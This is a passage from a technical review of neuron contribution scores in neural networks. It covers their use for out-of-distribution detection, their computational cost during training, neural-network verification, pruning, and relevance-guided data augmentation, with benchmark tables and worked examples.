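| GastroVision, DeiT | 0.754, 84% | 0.757, 81% | 0.820, 77% |

NERO was better than the energy score in every case, but it was not always the best of the 11 detectors in the study. On GastroVision with ResNet-18, NECO had a higher AUROC (0.798). All the GastroVision results are poor for a medical safeguard, since NERO accepted about three-quarters of the abnormal images.

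It is unclear how much of this comes from relevance, because Chhetri and colleagues did not test the distance, the bias term and the activation term separately. Mahalanobis distance is the closest thing to a control, since it also compares an image with class averages but uses activations instead of relevance. NERO had a higher AUROC than Mahalanobis distance in three of the four cases and a lower one in the fourth. This is some evidence that relevance helps, but the bias and activation terms could also explain the difference.

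### Neuron activation coverage, which uses several layers

Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron Activation Coverage*, borrow an idea from software testing, where code that the tests rarely run is more likely to hide bugs. By analogy, an input is suspicious if it puts neurons into states that were rare in training. A neuron's state is

σ(α × Σ [contribution to class c] × [p(c) − 1/C])

Here p(c) is the probability of class c, C is the number of classes, and the contribution is gradient times activation. The sigmoid function σ maps the result to between 0 and 1, and α sets its steepness.

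Suppose two classes have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and a neuron contributes +3 to the first logit and −1 to the second. The sum is 3 × 0.4 + (−1) × (−0.4) = 1.6. If both probabilities were 0.5, the sum would be zero regardless of the neuron's contributions.

The method divides each neuron's range of states into bins and counts how many training images fall into each bin. A new input's coverage for that neuron is the count in its bin divided by a set minimum, capped at 1. With a minimum of 50, a bin that holds 20 training images gives a coverage of 0.4, and one that holds 80 gives 1. The detector averages coverage over the neurons in each layer, adds the averages together, and flags the input as suspicious if the total is low.

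The ablations separate the parts of the formula, so they are unusually informative about contributions. This table gives ImageNet results for neurons from the last block of ResNet-50. "Confidence" means p(c) − 1/C.

| State computed from | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 45.7% | 0.894 |
| Gradient | 84.2% | 0.641 |
| Confidence | 59.4% | 0.810 |
| Activation and gradient | 43.4% | 0.889 |
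| Activation and confidence | 44.7% | 0.895 |
| Gradient and confidence | 49.3% | 0.879 |
| All three | 26.9% | 0.946 |

Turning activations into contributions made a large difference with the confidence term, but almost none without it. One likely reason is that the confidence term determines which class the contributions refer to. If the predicted class has a probability near 1, the sum is roughly the neuron's contribution to that class minus its average contribution to all classes. Without the term, the sum combines contributions to a thousand classes. If so, contributions help detection when they explain the label the network chose.

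Using more layers also helped, and was essential on CIFAR-100, where AUROC rose from 0.584 with the last block alone to 0.853 with two blocks and 0.870 with all four. On ImageNet the gain was small, from 0.946 to 0.953.

The method needs careful tuning. On CIFAR-10, using only the last block, FPR95 was 24% with α at 100 and 93% with α at 1,000. The best values of α ranged from 0.001 to 3,000, depending on the layer and the network. The researchers chose them with a validation set that included OOD images, as their benchmark allows. For ImageNet, those images came from OpenImage-O, which also supplied one of the three test sets, though the researchers excluded the tuning images from the test.

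### ADCP, which searches for useful paths

Each of Zhao and colleagues' critical detection paths runs through the whole network, with one neuron per layer. Their detector, ADCP (anomaly detection based on critical paths), builds 21 such paths for each class. An image's features on a path are the activations of the path's neurons. If a neuron is a channel, ADCP averages its activation over positions. ADCP never computes contributions.

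For each path, a one-class classifier learns what is normal from training images of the class. In its basic form, it finds the smallest sphere that contains most of their feature vectors. With centre m, radius R and feature vectors x(i) from n images, it minimises

R² + (1/(nν)) × Σ ξ(i), where ‖x(i) − m‖² ≤ R² + ξ(i) and every ξ(i) ≥ 0

Each ξ(i) measures how far an image lies outside the sphere, and ν sets how much of this the classifier allows. A kernel function lets the boundary take other shapes. A new image gets one score from each of the 21 classifiers for its predicted class, and a majority vote determines whether it counts as normal. If the classifiers disagree, the final score is the median of the majority's scores.

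For each path, the search tests 5,000 single-neuron changes on a sample of anomalies, with the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images. For OOD detection, the anomalies came from TinyImageNet, a set of everyday photographs, when the network was trained on CIFAR-10 or SVHN, and from Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, when it was trained on handwritten digits.

Zhao and colleagues applied the same classifiers to two kinds of paths chosen by contribution: the random chains from effective-path profiles that had detected the fooling images, and similar chains from profiles built with relevance propagation. This table gives AUROC for two networks trained on CIFAR-10, with the original effective-path detector in the first row.

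| Method | VGG-16, TinyImageNet | VGG-16, SVHN | ResNet, TinyImageNet | ResNet, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective-path overlap | 0.830 | 0.781 | 0.854 | 0.792 |
| Activations on effective paths | 0.959 | 0.954 | 0.978 | 0.972 |
| Activations on relevance paths | 0.958 | 0.947 | 0.977 | 0.973 |
| Activations on searched paths (ADCP) | 0.993 | 0.978 | 0.998 | 0.980 |

Most of the improvement came from looking at activation sizes on the path. The two ways of choosing neurons by contribution gave nearly the same results, and the search improved on both. For random noise, the best of the random starting paths sometimes did about as well as the search.

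Zhao and colleagues present ADCP as a general detector, but the search for its paths used TinyImageNet and Fashion-MNIST, which were also among the test sets. The search tried thousands of changes for each path, so it could fit a particular kind of anomaly much more closely than tuning a few settings could. It also took its normal images from the test set. In the table, the gain over contribution-based paths is larger on TinyImageNet than on SVHN, as expected if the search partly fitted TinyImageNet. For networks trained on SVHN, however, the gain is larger on CIFAR-10 than on TinyImageNet. The search did not use CIFAR-10, although its pictures of animals and vehicles have more in common with TinyImageNet than SVHN's house numbers do.

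The best evidence that ADCP generalizes comes from a CIFAR-10 test in which paths chosen with one kind of anomaly were used to detect a completely different kind. In most cases, paths chosen with adversarial images detected OOD images and noise about as well as paths chosen with OOD images did. Paths chosen with OOD images were usually slightly worse at detecting attacks than paths chosen with adversarial images, and in a few cases much worse. ADCP therefore seems to work on many anomalies it was not tuned on, but building it still requires some anomalies.

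### Whether the gains hold on a shared benchmark

Papers differ in the networks, test sets and competing methods they use, so their results are hard to compare. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) provides a common test platform, with results for nearly 40 methods on ImageNet. It also includes a "full-spectrum" setting, in which a detector should reject unknown classes but still accept known classes whose appearance has changed.

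*Neuron Activation Coverage* follows the OpenOOD protocol and compares its method with 21 others. This table gives some results for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The near-OOD images come from CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which show everyday things, as CIFAR-10 does, but from other classes. KNN compares an input with its nearest neighbours in the training data.

| Detector | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
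| Highest probability | 0.880 | 48% |
| Energy | 0.876 | 61% |
| ReAct | 0.871 | 64% |
| DICE | 0.783 | 70% |
| KNN | 0.906 | 34% |
| Neuron activation coverage | 0.909 | 31% |

The simple probability did slightly better than the energy score, which was meant to replace it, and much better than DICE, which was meant to improve the energy score. The original DICE experiments used a different network, DenseNet-101, and test images that were mostly textures, scenes and house numbers. Either difference could explain the reversal. A near-OOD image probably triggers many of a class's usual features, so detecting it may depend on evidence against the class, much of which DICE discards.

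Coverage had the best results, but its AUROC was only 0.002 higher than that of KNN, which uses no contributions. Its advantage was larger on test sets further from the training data. With a CIFAR-10 classifier, its average FPR95 over four such sets was 18%, compared with 24% for KNN. With a CIFAR-100 classifier, it was 40%, compared with 51% for the best competitor. But it did badly on one set, the Places365 photographs of scenes, where its AUROC was 0.731, compared with 0.834 for another method.

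The choice of network can also reverse the ranking of two methods. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, ASH, which modifies activations, had an average AUROC of 0.957 over three test sets, slightly above the 0.953 of neuron activation coverage. With a vision transformer, ASH fell to 0.516, close to chance, while coverage scored 0.932.

The comparison does not include LINe, NERO or ADCP, so we have less reason to trust that their gains would hold elsewhere. Xu and Yang instead reshape the contributions during training, as a later section describes.

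### Different neurons outside the training domain

All these detectors assume that a network uses its neurons differently on unfamiliar inputs. *Which Neurons Matter in IR* (Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues, 2024) looks for such a difference in MonoBERT, a language model trained on general web searches to judge whether a passage answers a search query. The paper computes the conductance of MonoBERT's neurons on web searches and on seven other datasets, including medical, financial and news searches, then compares the highest-scoring neurons across datasets.

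Some neurons were important on every dataset. The sets of important neurons for the unfamiliar domains tended to overlap more with one another than with the set for web searches, which suggests that the model handles unfamiliar text partly with different neurons. However, the separation between pairs of datasets was clear only after the researchers excluded two of the seven.

Removing neurons gave weaker support. Setting the neurons shared by the unfamiliar domains to zero had no statistically significant effect on the quality of the rankings. But removing the top 1% of neurons for marking passages as irrelevant in web searches roughly halved the quality of the rankings, both on web searches and on five other subjects. The comparison is uneven because the shared sets contain fewer neurons. Still, this model's rankings outside the training domain also depended heavily on the neurons that mattered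 most within it.

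## What each method costs beside a training step

A typical training run on ImageNet goes through 1.28 million images about 90 times, so analyzing every image on every pass would require about 115 million analyses. An extra hundredth of a second per analysis adds 13 days to the run, and an extra second adds more than three and a half years.

### Counting passes

A convenient unit of compute is one forward pass on one image. A backward pass takes about two units, because each layer requires two calculations, each roughly the size of its forward calculation. One finds the derivatives with respect to the activations, which are used to continue the backward pass through the previous layer. The other finds the derivatives with respect to the weights, which are used to update them. A training step therefore takes about three units per image.

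Most contribution scores need derivatives only for the activations, so software that skips the weight derivatives can halve the computation in their backward passes. This table counts every backward pass as two forward passes, so it slightly overstates the computation that gradient-based methods need.

| Method | Work per image | Forward passes | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation, relevance propagation | One extra backward pass | 2 | 0.7 |
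| Learned gates | 30 forward and backward passes | 90 | 30 |
| Conductance, 50 steps | 50 forward and backward passes | 150 | 50 |
| Removing each channel of VGG-16 | 4,224 forward passes | 4,224 | 1,408 |
| Shapley values, 1,000 orderings of those channels | 4,224 forward passes per ordering | 4.2 million | 1.4 million |

Gradient times activation can add even less computation to training, since the training step already computes a derivative for every activation. But these are derivatives of the loss, not of a logit. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the derivative with respect to the correct class's logit is that class's probability minus 1. Once the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, this factor is −0.01. Scores computed from the loss derivatives therefore shrink towards zero as the network learns to classify an image, even if the neurons contribute more to the logit.

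Explaining the logit itself takes one extra backward pass. That pass can cover a whole batch if it starts from the sum of the images' logits, because each image's scores depend only on that image (unless batch normalisation mixes the images). DeepLIFT also needs a forward pass on the reference input, but its results can be reused for every image until the weights change.

Computing the last hidden layer's contributions to the logits needs no extra pass, because each contribution is a weight times an activation, and the forward pass already does these multiplications. Xu and Yang call this calculation "computationally efficient" and use it at every training step.

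Removal takes a lot of computation because each neuron needs its own run of the network. Treating each channel as one neuron greatly reduces the number of runs, since the convolutional layers of VGG-16 have 13.5 million separate activations. A program can also save work by rerunning only the layers after the removed channel. Khakzar and colleagues still considered exact removal "computationally expensive" and replaced it with gradient times activation.

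The compute needed for removal grows with the number of inputs as well as the number of neurons. Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025), in *NEAT*, describe many attribution methods for language models as "computationally expensive at the neuron level". They average the model's final representations of 2,000 sentences about a concept, such as hate speech, into one vector, then feed that vector to the model and test each neuron once instead of once per sentence. For GPT-2 Large, which has about 184,000 neurons, this takes 184,000 tests instead of 369 million. The resulting scores describe the concept as a whole and cannot explain the model's output for any one sentence. Each test also sends the changed layer's output straight to the final logits, so it misses any effect that passes through later layers.

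Neuron Shapley produces one set of scores for a whole network, so its computation is easier to compare with a full training run. Ghorbani and Zou report 3,000 sampled orderings for Inception-v3, with fewer than 1,500 removals in most of them. They give the total as about 45 million forward passes, but 3,000 times 1,500 is only 4.5 million. Each pass covers a batch of 128 images, so even the lower figure comes to 576 million single-image passes. That is about 1.7 times the work of a 90-epoch ImageNet training run, and the higher figure would be 17 times.

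### Measured times

Qiu and colleagues timed both learned gates and their own method, effective paths. Zhang and colleagues timed NNSlicer on a server with two GTX 1080 Ti graphics cards and two 16-core processors. The table gives seconds per image.

| Method | AlexNet | ResNet18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned gates | 106.4 | – | 406.3 |
| Effective path, all layers | 1.43 | – | 68.32 |
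| Effective path, last layers only | 0.43 | – | 0.83 |
| NNSlicer, one image at a time | – | 552.6 | – |
| NNSlicer, in batches | – | 41.2 | – |

Computing the full effective path of every image at every step of a 90-epoch ImageNet training run with ResNet-50 would take about 250 years on one such machine (1.28 million images × 90 epochs × 68.32 seconds per image). Tracing only the last layers would take about 3 years, and learned gates would take almost 1,500 years.

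The partial path detects adversarial inputs almost as well as the full path. On ResNet-50, Qiu and colleagues found that detection stopped improving within the last ten layers. The saving is 82 times on ResNet-50, compared with about 3 times on AlexNet, because ResNet-50 has many more early layers to skip.

NNSlicer is also too slow for training. At 41.2 seconds per image, one pass through a training set the size of CIFAR-10's (50,000 images) would take 24 days. Zhang and colleagues call the tool "scalable and efficient", which is reasonable for their purpose, since a developer investigating a few suspicious predictions can wait about nine minutes for each.

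### Slow methods and slow software

The measured times are far longer than the pass counts suggest. Learning gates on ResNet-50 took 406 seconds per image for 30 forward and backward passes, or 13.5 seconds per pair. By a cautious estimate, one graphics card of the period could train ResNet-50 on 100 images per second, or 0.01 seconds per image. At that rate, learning the gates should take about 0.3 seconds per image.

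The original experiments also suggest that faster gate learning was possible. Wang and colleagues learned gates for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images on VGG-16, a much larger network than AlexNet. Even at the AlexNet speed of 106.4 seconds per image, this would have taken one machine 62 days, so they probably had faster code or many machines. Each image has its own gates, which do not interact with those of other images, so a program can learn gates for a whole batch at once. Gate learning, which Qiu and colleagues say "takes a long time to process a single image", is therefore slow partly because of the software.

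NNSlicer reports that batching cut the time for a forward pass through ResNet18, including recording activations, from 9.6 seconds to 0.8 seconds per image, although the arithmetic is the same. Even 0.8 seconds is very slow for this network, so most of the time must have been overhead.

The backward trace takes 98% of NNSlicer's time on single images. It runs on CPU cores instead of GPUs, and at each neuron it sorts the contributions of all its input neurons. This kind of sorting is hard to do in parallel on a GPU. The whole analysis was 14 times slower on ResNet18 than on ResNet10.

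Effective paths have the same problem. In the Ptolemy paper, Gan and colleagues found that a full trace on ResNet-50 takes about 51 times as long as a prediction, or as long as 17 training steps. By the estimate above, Qiu and colleagues' 68 seconds is as long as more than 6,800 training steps. Both groups measured tracing in software, so much of the 250 years comes from Qiu and colleagues' slow implementation. Even if a trace took only as long as 17 training steps, tracing every image would make training 18 times as long.

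A shorter formula can remove most of the computation needed for conductance. When Ghorbani and Zou compared conductance with Neuron Shapley on Inception-v3, they used 100 images and 50 steps and computed each filter's score separately. This took about 46 million gradient computations and 19 hours on 100 machines, compared with 21 hours for Neuron Shapley. The shorter formula gets every neuron's score from the same 100 × 50 = 5,000 forward and backward passes, so the similar running times they reported are no longer a fair comparison of the two methods.

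*Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, which derives that formula, also reports its speed. Conductance took 564 seconds with 10 steps and 1,083 seconds with 100, while DeepLIFT and gradient times the difference from the reference each took about 14 seconds on the same task. The conductance times imply a fixed overhead of about 500 seconds plus less than 6 seconds per step. The program processed one image at a time, and the researchers expected better batching to make it faster.

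### Scores that go out of date

A post-hoc analysis can be slow because the network no longer changes, but during training the weights change after every batch. With 256 images per batch, scores computed at the start of an ImageNet epoch are about 5,000 updates old by the end.

A small change in one weight can change the conductances substantially. In the small network, moving the constant in y from −1 to −1.5 would halve both conductances. At −2, y would be zero everywhere between the baseline and the input (1, 2), so both conductances would be zero.

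Qiu and colleagues examined how class profiles change while a ResNet trains, and found three phases:

1. The profiles stay the same size, but those of different classes become more similar.
2. The profiles shrink rapidly, and different classes start to use different weights.
3. The number of connections stops falling and the number of weights rises slightly, while the classes continue to separate.

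A profile can lose connections without losing weights because a convolutional layer uses each weight at many positions. If a profile has lost connections since early in training, a detector that uses the early version would accept paths that the network has stopped using for that class.

How hard it is to keep a profile current depends on how it combines the images. NNSlicer needs each neuron's average activation over the whole training set. Zhang and colleagues leave this step out of their timings because it "only needs to run once for a model". Repeating it after every epoch would take one more forward pass per image and make training about a third longer. A moving average, which gives recent batches more weight, would avoid this extra pass because training already computes the activations. Xu and Yang use a moving average to update the threshold in their training method.

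The profiles that Qiu and colleagues use are harder to update because each is a union of paths. Adding new paths doesn't remove old connections, so removing them requires rebuilding the profile. Rebuilding the profiles from all of ImageNet's training images would take 2.8 years with full ResNet-50 paths and 12 days with partial ones. Gan and colleagues found that profiles grow little after 100 images per class. Rebuilding from that many images with partial paths would take 23 hours, which is feasible a few times during a long training run but not after every epoch.

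### Memory, classes and second derivatives

Gradient times activation uses activations that a training step already stores, but path methods need much more memory. ResNet-50 has about 4 billion connections when every position is counted separately, so a class profile with one bit per connection takes half a gigabyte, and profiles for 1,000 classes take 500 gigabytes. Recording weights instead of connections reduces this to about 3 megabytes per class. Qiu and colleagues found that detection on AlexNet was just as accurate with weights. Storing the learned gates of every ImageNet training image would take about 77 gigabytes for ResNet-50, and the gates would soon be out of date.

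A backward pass gives each neuron's contribution to only one output, so covering all 1,000 ImageNet logits takes 1,000 backward passes, or as much computation as 667 training steps. Removal needs no extra reruns for more classes, because each rerun of the network gives the change in every logit. With 4,224 channels, however, removal still takes about twice as much computation as gradients. The last hidden layer is again the exception, because its contributions to all the logits come from the forward pass.

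Some uses put the scores into the loss, for example to penalise a network for relying too much on one neuron. Training then has to differentiate the scores with respect to each weight. In the small network, the weight v from h1 to y is 1. The gradient times activation score of h1 is 3 × v, where 3 is the activation of h1 and v is the derivative of y with respect to h1. This score already contains a derivative, so differentiating it with respect to v requires a second derivative.

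Software can differentiate the scores by running a backward pass through the backward pass that computes them. If the forward pass takes one unit of compute, the pass that computes the scores takes about one more, and going back through both takes about four. The total is about six units, twice as much as an ordinary training step. Conductance with 50 steps would take about as much compute as 100 training steps. The software must also keep the intermediate results of both passes in memory.

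In a ReLU network, these second derivatives show how a weight changes the score while the same neurons stay active, but not that a slightly larger change would switch a neuron off. Effective paths and NNSlicer are even harder to put into a loss. A connection is either on a path or not, and NNSlicer adds up signs, so a small change in a weight usually leaves the score unchanged and occasionally makes it jump. Training therefore can't optimize these scores with ordinary gradients.

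Training doesn't need second derivatives if the scores only guide a decision, such as which neurons to prune, because it can then treat the scores as fixed numbers. Contributions from the last hidden layer don't require second derivatives either, because each one is a weight times an activation, not a derivative.

### Bounds for a whole region of inputs

Other methods follow a whole region of inputs through the network instead of a single input. The simplest, interval analysis, computes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron's value. Abstract interpretation is the general term for computing with sets of possible values. These methods are closer to static program analysis because their results hold for every input in the region.

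If x1 in the small network can be anything from 0.9 to 1.1, and x2 anything from 1.9 to 2.1, then h1 lies between 2.8 and 3.2, and h2 between 0.8 and 1.2. Interval analysis combines the lowest h1 with the highest h2, and the highest h1 with the lowest h2, which gives a range for y of 0.6 to 1.4. But y equals 2·x1 − 1 here, so its true range is 0.8 to 1.2. The computed range is twice as wide because the method treats h1 and h2 as independent, although both depend on the same inputs.

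Interval analysis takes only as much computation as a few forward passes, but its error grows quickly with depth. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) replaced some of the limits from a more precise method with interval limits, in networks that classify handwritten digits. This moved the final lower limit by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and by 792 in a six-layer one.

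The more precise method, CROWN, works backwards from the output and tracks how each quantity depends on the inputs. In the small network, it would find the exact range. If a ReLU might be on or off within the region, CROWN encloses it between two straight lines, which makes the result less precise. To draw these lines, it first needs limits for the hidden neurons, and good limits require further backward calculations.

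If the limits are still too loose to prove that the label stays the same, a verifier can split the region into two cases for each undecided neuron, one with the neuron on and one with it off. Thirty undecided neurons can produce a billion cases, and no known method avoids such growth in the worst case. Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that the practical limit is often the graphics card's memory. When the verifier splits cases, most of the memory holds the settings it optimises for each neuron, not the network's weights.

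In 2020, Zhang and colleagues wrote that most such techniques could not handle the large networks of the time. They have improved since. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the problems that current tools had to attempt:

| Network | Parameters | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 6 hours for 18 questions |
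| ResNets on CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds per question |
| Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds per question |

Each question is whether any change within given limits can alter the label of one image. The easiest VGG-16 questions allow changes to only one pixel. The transformers' designers made them shallow and narrow to keep verification feasible. The table gives time limits, not the tools' running times, and one team that supplied a benchmark notes that a single question can take several days. If every image took the full 100 seconds, one pass through CIFAR-100's 50,000 training images would take 58 days.

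Precise verification is therefore still much too slow to run at every training step, but interval analysis is fast enough. Several of the competition's networks were trained with interval bounds to make them easier to verify later.

Neither kind of analysis replaces a contribution score. Activation limits can prove that a neuron stays off throughout a region, so it contributes nothing to any prediction there if the baseline is zero. If a neuron can be on, the limits give its range of possible activations but not its share of the class score.

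### Which methods are too slow for training

Gradient times activation, relevance propagation and DeepLIFT take less time per image than one extra training step, and computing contributions from the last hidden layer takes almost no time. These methods are therefore not too slow to use during training.

The training time added by conductance and learned gates depends on how many images are scored. Scoring every image would make training 51 times as long with 50-step conductance and 31 times as long with gates. Scoring one image in 1,000 would add only 5% and 3%, respectively, if the software ran about as fast as the pass counts predict. Scoring that few images may be enough to monitor how a network's neurons change, but not to adjust the loss for every image.

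Full effective paths and NNSlicer were too slow in the versions timed in their papers. Analyzing only one image in 1,000 would cut the time for full paths on ResNet-50 from 250 years to three months, and for partial paths from 3 years to about a day. Better software could reduce both times, but the sorting would still be hard to do efficiently on graphics cards.

The claim does hold for removal and Shapley sampling. Removing each channel of VGG-16 in turn for one image in 1,000 would more than double the computation needed for training. Ghorbani and Zou name the "large computational cost" of Neuron Shapley as a drawback. They suggest repeated rounds of scoring the neurons, changing the network and retraining it, which would need new scores only once per round. Even by the lower count, each round of scoring on Inception-v3 would take more computation than a full 90-epoch training run.

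## Contribution scores used during training

Researchers have used neuron scores during training for years, though many are slow to compute. *Efficient and Flexible Neural Network Training through Layer-wise Feedback Propagation* (Weber, Berend and colleagues, 2023) lists earlier methods that use explanation scores to mask features, guide dropout, adjust gradients, and protect the neurons that matter for an old task while the network learns a new one. The methods below keep the extra computation small, mostly by reusing numbers that a training step already produces.

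### Capping contributions in the last layer

In March 2026, Xu and Yang introduced SPCP (shaping parameter contribution patterns). It trains a classifier to spread its evidence over more units, so that an unfamiliar input cannot get a confident label by driving a few of them too hard. SPCP limits each weight-times-activation contribution in the last layer to a threshold λ before adding them up:

logit for class c = Σ min(w(i, c) × a(i), λ) + bias of class c

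Negative contributions stay as they are.

The whisker unit described earlier adds 6 to the "cat" logit for a real cat and 24 for a patterned fabric. Suppose two other units, for ears and fur, add 2 and 1 for the cat and nothing for the fabric. The bias is zero and λ is 4.

| | Whiskers | Ears | Fur | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, no cap | 6 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Fabric, no cap | 24 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
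| Cat, capped | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Fabric, capped | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The cap also changes what the network learns. Once the whisker contribution is above 4, a small change in its weight or activation no longer affects the logit, so training can raise the cat's logit only through the ears and fur. If those contributions grow to 4 each, the cat's logit rises to 12, while the fabric's stays at 4.

The threshold moves during training. For each image in a batch, Xu and Yang list the contributions of every unit to every class (5,120 numbers for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10) and find the value that only the top ρ per cent exceed. If v is the average of these values over the batch, then

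new λ = 0.999 × old λ + 0.001 × v

λ starts at 1,000, which is far too high to cap anything, so the network can learn freely at first. After 18 of the 100 epochs on CIFAR-10, the starting value still adds about 1 to the threshold. When Xu and Yang instead fixed λ at its final value throughout, results were worse.

This table gives the FPR95 of a ResNet-18 on the OpenOOD test sets, with the energy score as the detector. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

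| Training data | OOD images | Ordinary training | SPCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 61.3% | 31.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 41.7% | 20.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 55.6% | 55.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 56.6% | 50.6% |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 60.2% | 59.8% |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 34.9% | 30.4% |

The large gains are all on CIFAR-10, and they look larger than they are because the energy score does badly there. Using the highest probability as the detector, with no change to training, gives 48% on near-OOD images and 32% on far-OOD images. SPCP had almost no effect on ImageNet-200's near-OOD images, where the highest probability from an ordinary network did better (54.8%).

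One likely reason for the difference is how strict the cap was. The best value of ρ was 30% for CIFAR-10, but only 0.5% for CIFAR-100 and 0.2% for ImageNet-200. Xu and Yang suggest that when there are many classes, a strict cap makes the classes harder to separate.

Other training methods beat SPCP on several of these tests. T2FNorm, which normalises the last hidden layer's activations during training, reached 26.5% and 12.8% on CIFAR-10's near- and far-OOD images. LogitNorm, which does the same to the logits, reached 29.3% and 13.8%. Both also beat SPCP on ImageNet-200. However, adding SPCP to LogitNorm reduced far-OOD FPR95 on ImageNet-200 from 26.1% to 22.0%, the lowest figure in the comparison.

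Xu and Yang also tested the cap on CIFAR-100 separately in training and at inference, when the finished network classifies new images.

| Contributions capped | Near-OOD FPR95 | Far-OOD FPR95 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 55.6% | 56.6% | 77.3% |
| At inference only | 60.3% | 53.7% | 76.9% |
| In training only | 55.5% | 52.0% | 77.7% |
| Both | 55.2% | 50.6% | 77.7% |

Most of the far-OOD gain therefore comes from training, and adding the cap only after training makes near-OOD detection worse. The difference between the last two rows is smaller than the variation between runs. A penalty on weight size was less effective than the cap, with a far-OOD FPR95 of 53.9% at the best of five penalty strengths. This suggests that limiting the product of weight and activation helps more than limiting the weight alone.

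SPCP barely slows training. One pass through the CIFAR-10 training images took 8.19 seconds instead of 7.82 (5% more), and one through ImageNet-200 took 521.84 seconds instead of 515.71 (1% more). Xu and Yang say they work only in the last layer because doing so is efficient and because that layer captures the high-level features most useful for recognising unfamiliar inputs.

Computation therefore influenced the design. Capping the contributions of neurons in earlier layers to the logits would take an extra backward pass and second derivatives. Even in the last layer, the network can no longer use an ordinary matrix multiplication, because the cap applies to each product before they are summed. ImageNet-200 involves 102,400 products per image, so Xu and Yang save time by estimating the threshold from 16 of the 256 images in each batch.

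### Pruning with gradients from training

Pruning removes a network's least important neurons. Measuring importance directly means removing each neuron in turn, so Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, estimate it from the gradients that training already computes. They define a channel's importance as the squared change in the loss when the channel is removed.

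The estimate comes from multiplying each channel by a hypothetical gate set to 1 and differentiating the loss with respect to that gate. The derivative equals the sum of gradient times activation over the channel's positions. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) explains that this is a first-order Taylor approximation of the effect of removing the channel. Molchanov and colleagues square the derivative, so a channel that raises the loss can rank as high as one that lowers it.

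Most modern image classifiers make the calculation even easier. Their batch normalisation layers rescale each channel to a standard range, then multiply it by a trained scale γ and add a trained shift β. If E is the loss, the derivative for a gate placed after this layer is

γ × ∂E/∂γ + β × ∂E/∂β

Training needs both derivatives anyway to update γ and β, so the score takes only a few more multiplications per channel.

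Molchanov and colleagues compared the scores with the effect of removing each channel in three ImageNet classifiers. The rank correlation across all layers was between 0.932 and 0.999, compared with 0.300 to 0.812 for the size of the weights. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, moving the gate from after batch normalisation to before it reduced the correlation from 0.924 to 0.295. This is probably because batch normalisation undoes any small rescaling of the channel, so the derivative is close to zero even if the channel is important.

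"Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning" prunes a network by continuing to train it on ImageNet and removing the 100 lowest-scoring channels after every 30 batches. ResNet-101 lost 30% of its parameters and 40% of its computation, while its error rate rose from 22.63% to 22.65%. The paper describes the overhead of scoring as minimal but does not give a measurement.

*Speeding up convolutional networks pruning with coarse ranking* (2019) saves computation in a similar way. It ranks filters using activations and gradients recorded while the network is already training between rounds of pruning, whereas the usual procedure runs the whole training set through the network again. The paper reports almost identical results.

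These scores suit pruning better than explanation because they describe the average loss, not a single prediction. If a channel raises the loss by 2 on one image and lowers it by 2 on another in the same batch, the two effects cancel and the channel scores zero.

### Using relevance to alter the training data

Scores can also influence training without changing the loss or the network. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *EventRPG*, use relevance propagation to decide how to alter training examples. Their data come from event cameras, which record only changes in brightness. The classifiers are spiking networks, whose neurons send all-or-nothing signals over a series of time steps. EventRPG alters the recordings in two ways:

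- **Dropping.** It deletes recorded events at random, more often where relevance is high. Deleting background would hardly affect the prediction, so the network would learn little from it.
- **Mixing.** It draws a box around the relevant part of each of two recordings, moves the boxes so that they overlap as little as possible, and combines the recordings. The new label is a mixture based on the boxes' visible areas. If the boxes cover 600 and 400 pixels and the second hides 100 pixels of the first, the label is 500/900 of the first class and 400/900 of the second.

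On N-Caltech101, a set of object recordings, EventRPG raised accuracy from 75.7% without augmentation to 85.6%, whereas deleting events at random reduced it to 74.0%. Part of EventRPG's gain comes from the ordinary geometric changes it also applies to the recordings, rather than from relevance. A test on sign-language gestures separates these two effects better. With the same network and training settings, an earlier method based on geometric changes raised accuracy from 85.4% to 87.8%, and EventRPG raised it to 91.6%.

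The relevance pass can stop at a hidden layer instead of going back to the input. For one spiking network, this reduced the time per map from 0.072 to 0.032 seconds. Accuracy was slightly lower on N-Caltech101 (85.0%) but slightly higher on a second dataset, so the later layers seem to provide enough information. A graphics card can also process a whole batch at once, and with more than four recordings per card, EventRPG took about as long as augmentation methods that don't compute relevance.

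### Relevance as the training signal

Weber and colleagues replace the gradient with layer-wise feedback propagation, which assigns each output a reward based on how good it was. The method then uses the rules of relevance propagation to divide the reward among the neurons and connections that produced the output. Training strengthens connections that receive a positive reward and weakens those that receive a negative one.

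With a reward of 1 for y in the small network, the basic rule gives h1 a score of +3 and h2 a score of −1. Training therefore strengthens the connection from h1 and weakens the negative connection from h2, and both changes raise y. With a reward of −1, training would do the opposite and y would fall.

The method doesn't need derivatives, so it can train spiking networks, whose outputs jump instead of changing smoothly. The reward can also come from a measure that has no useful derivative, such as the number of edits needed to correct a word. Weber and colleagues say the method takes a comparable amount of computation to gradient descent, because the modified backward pass replaces the ordinary one.

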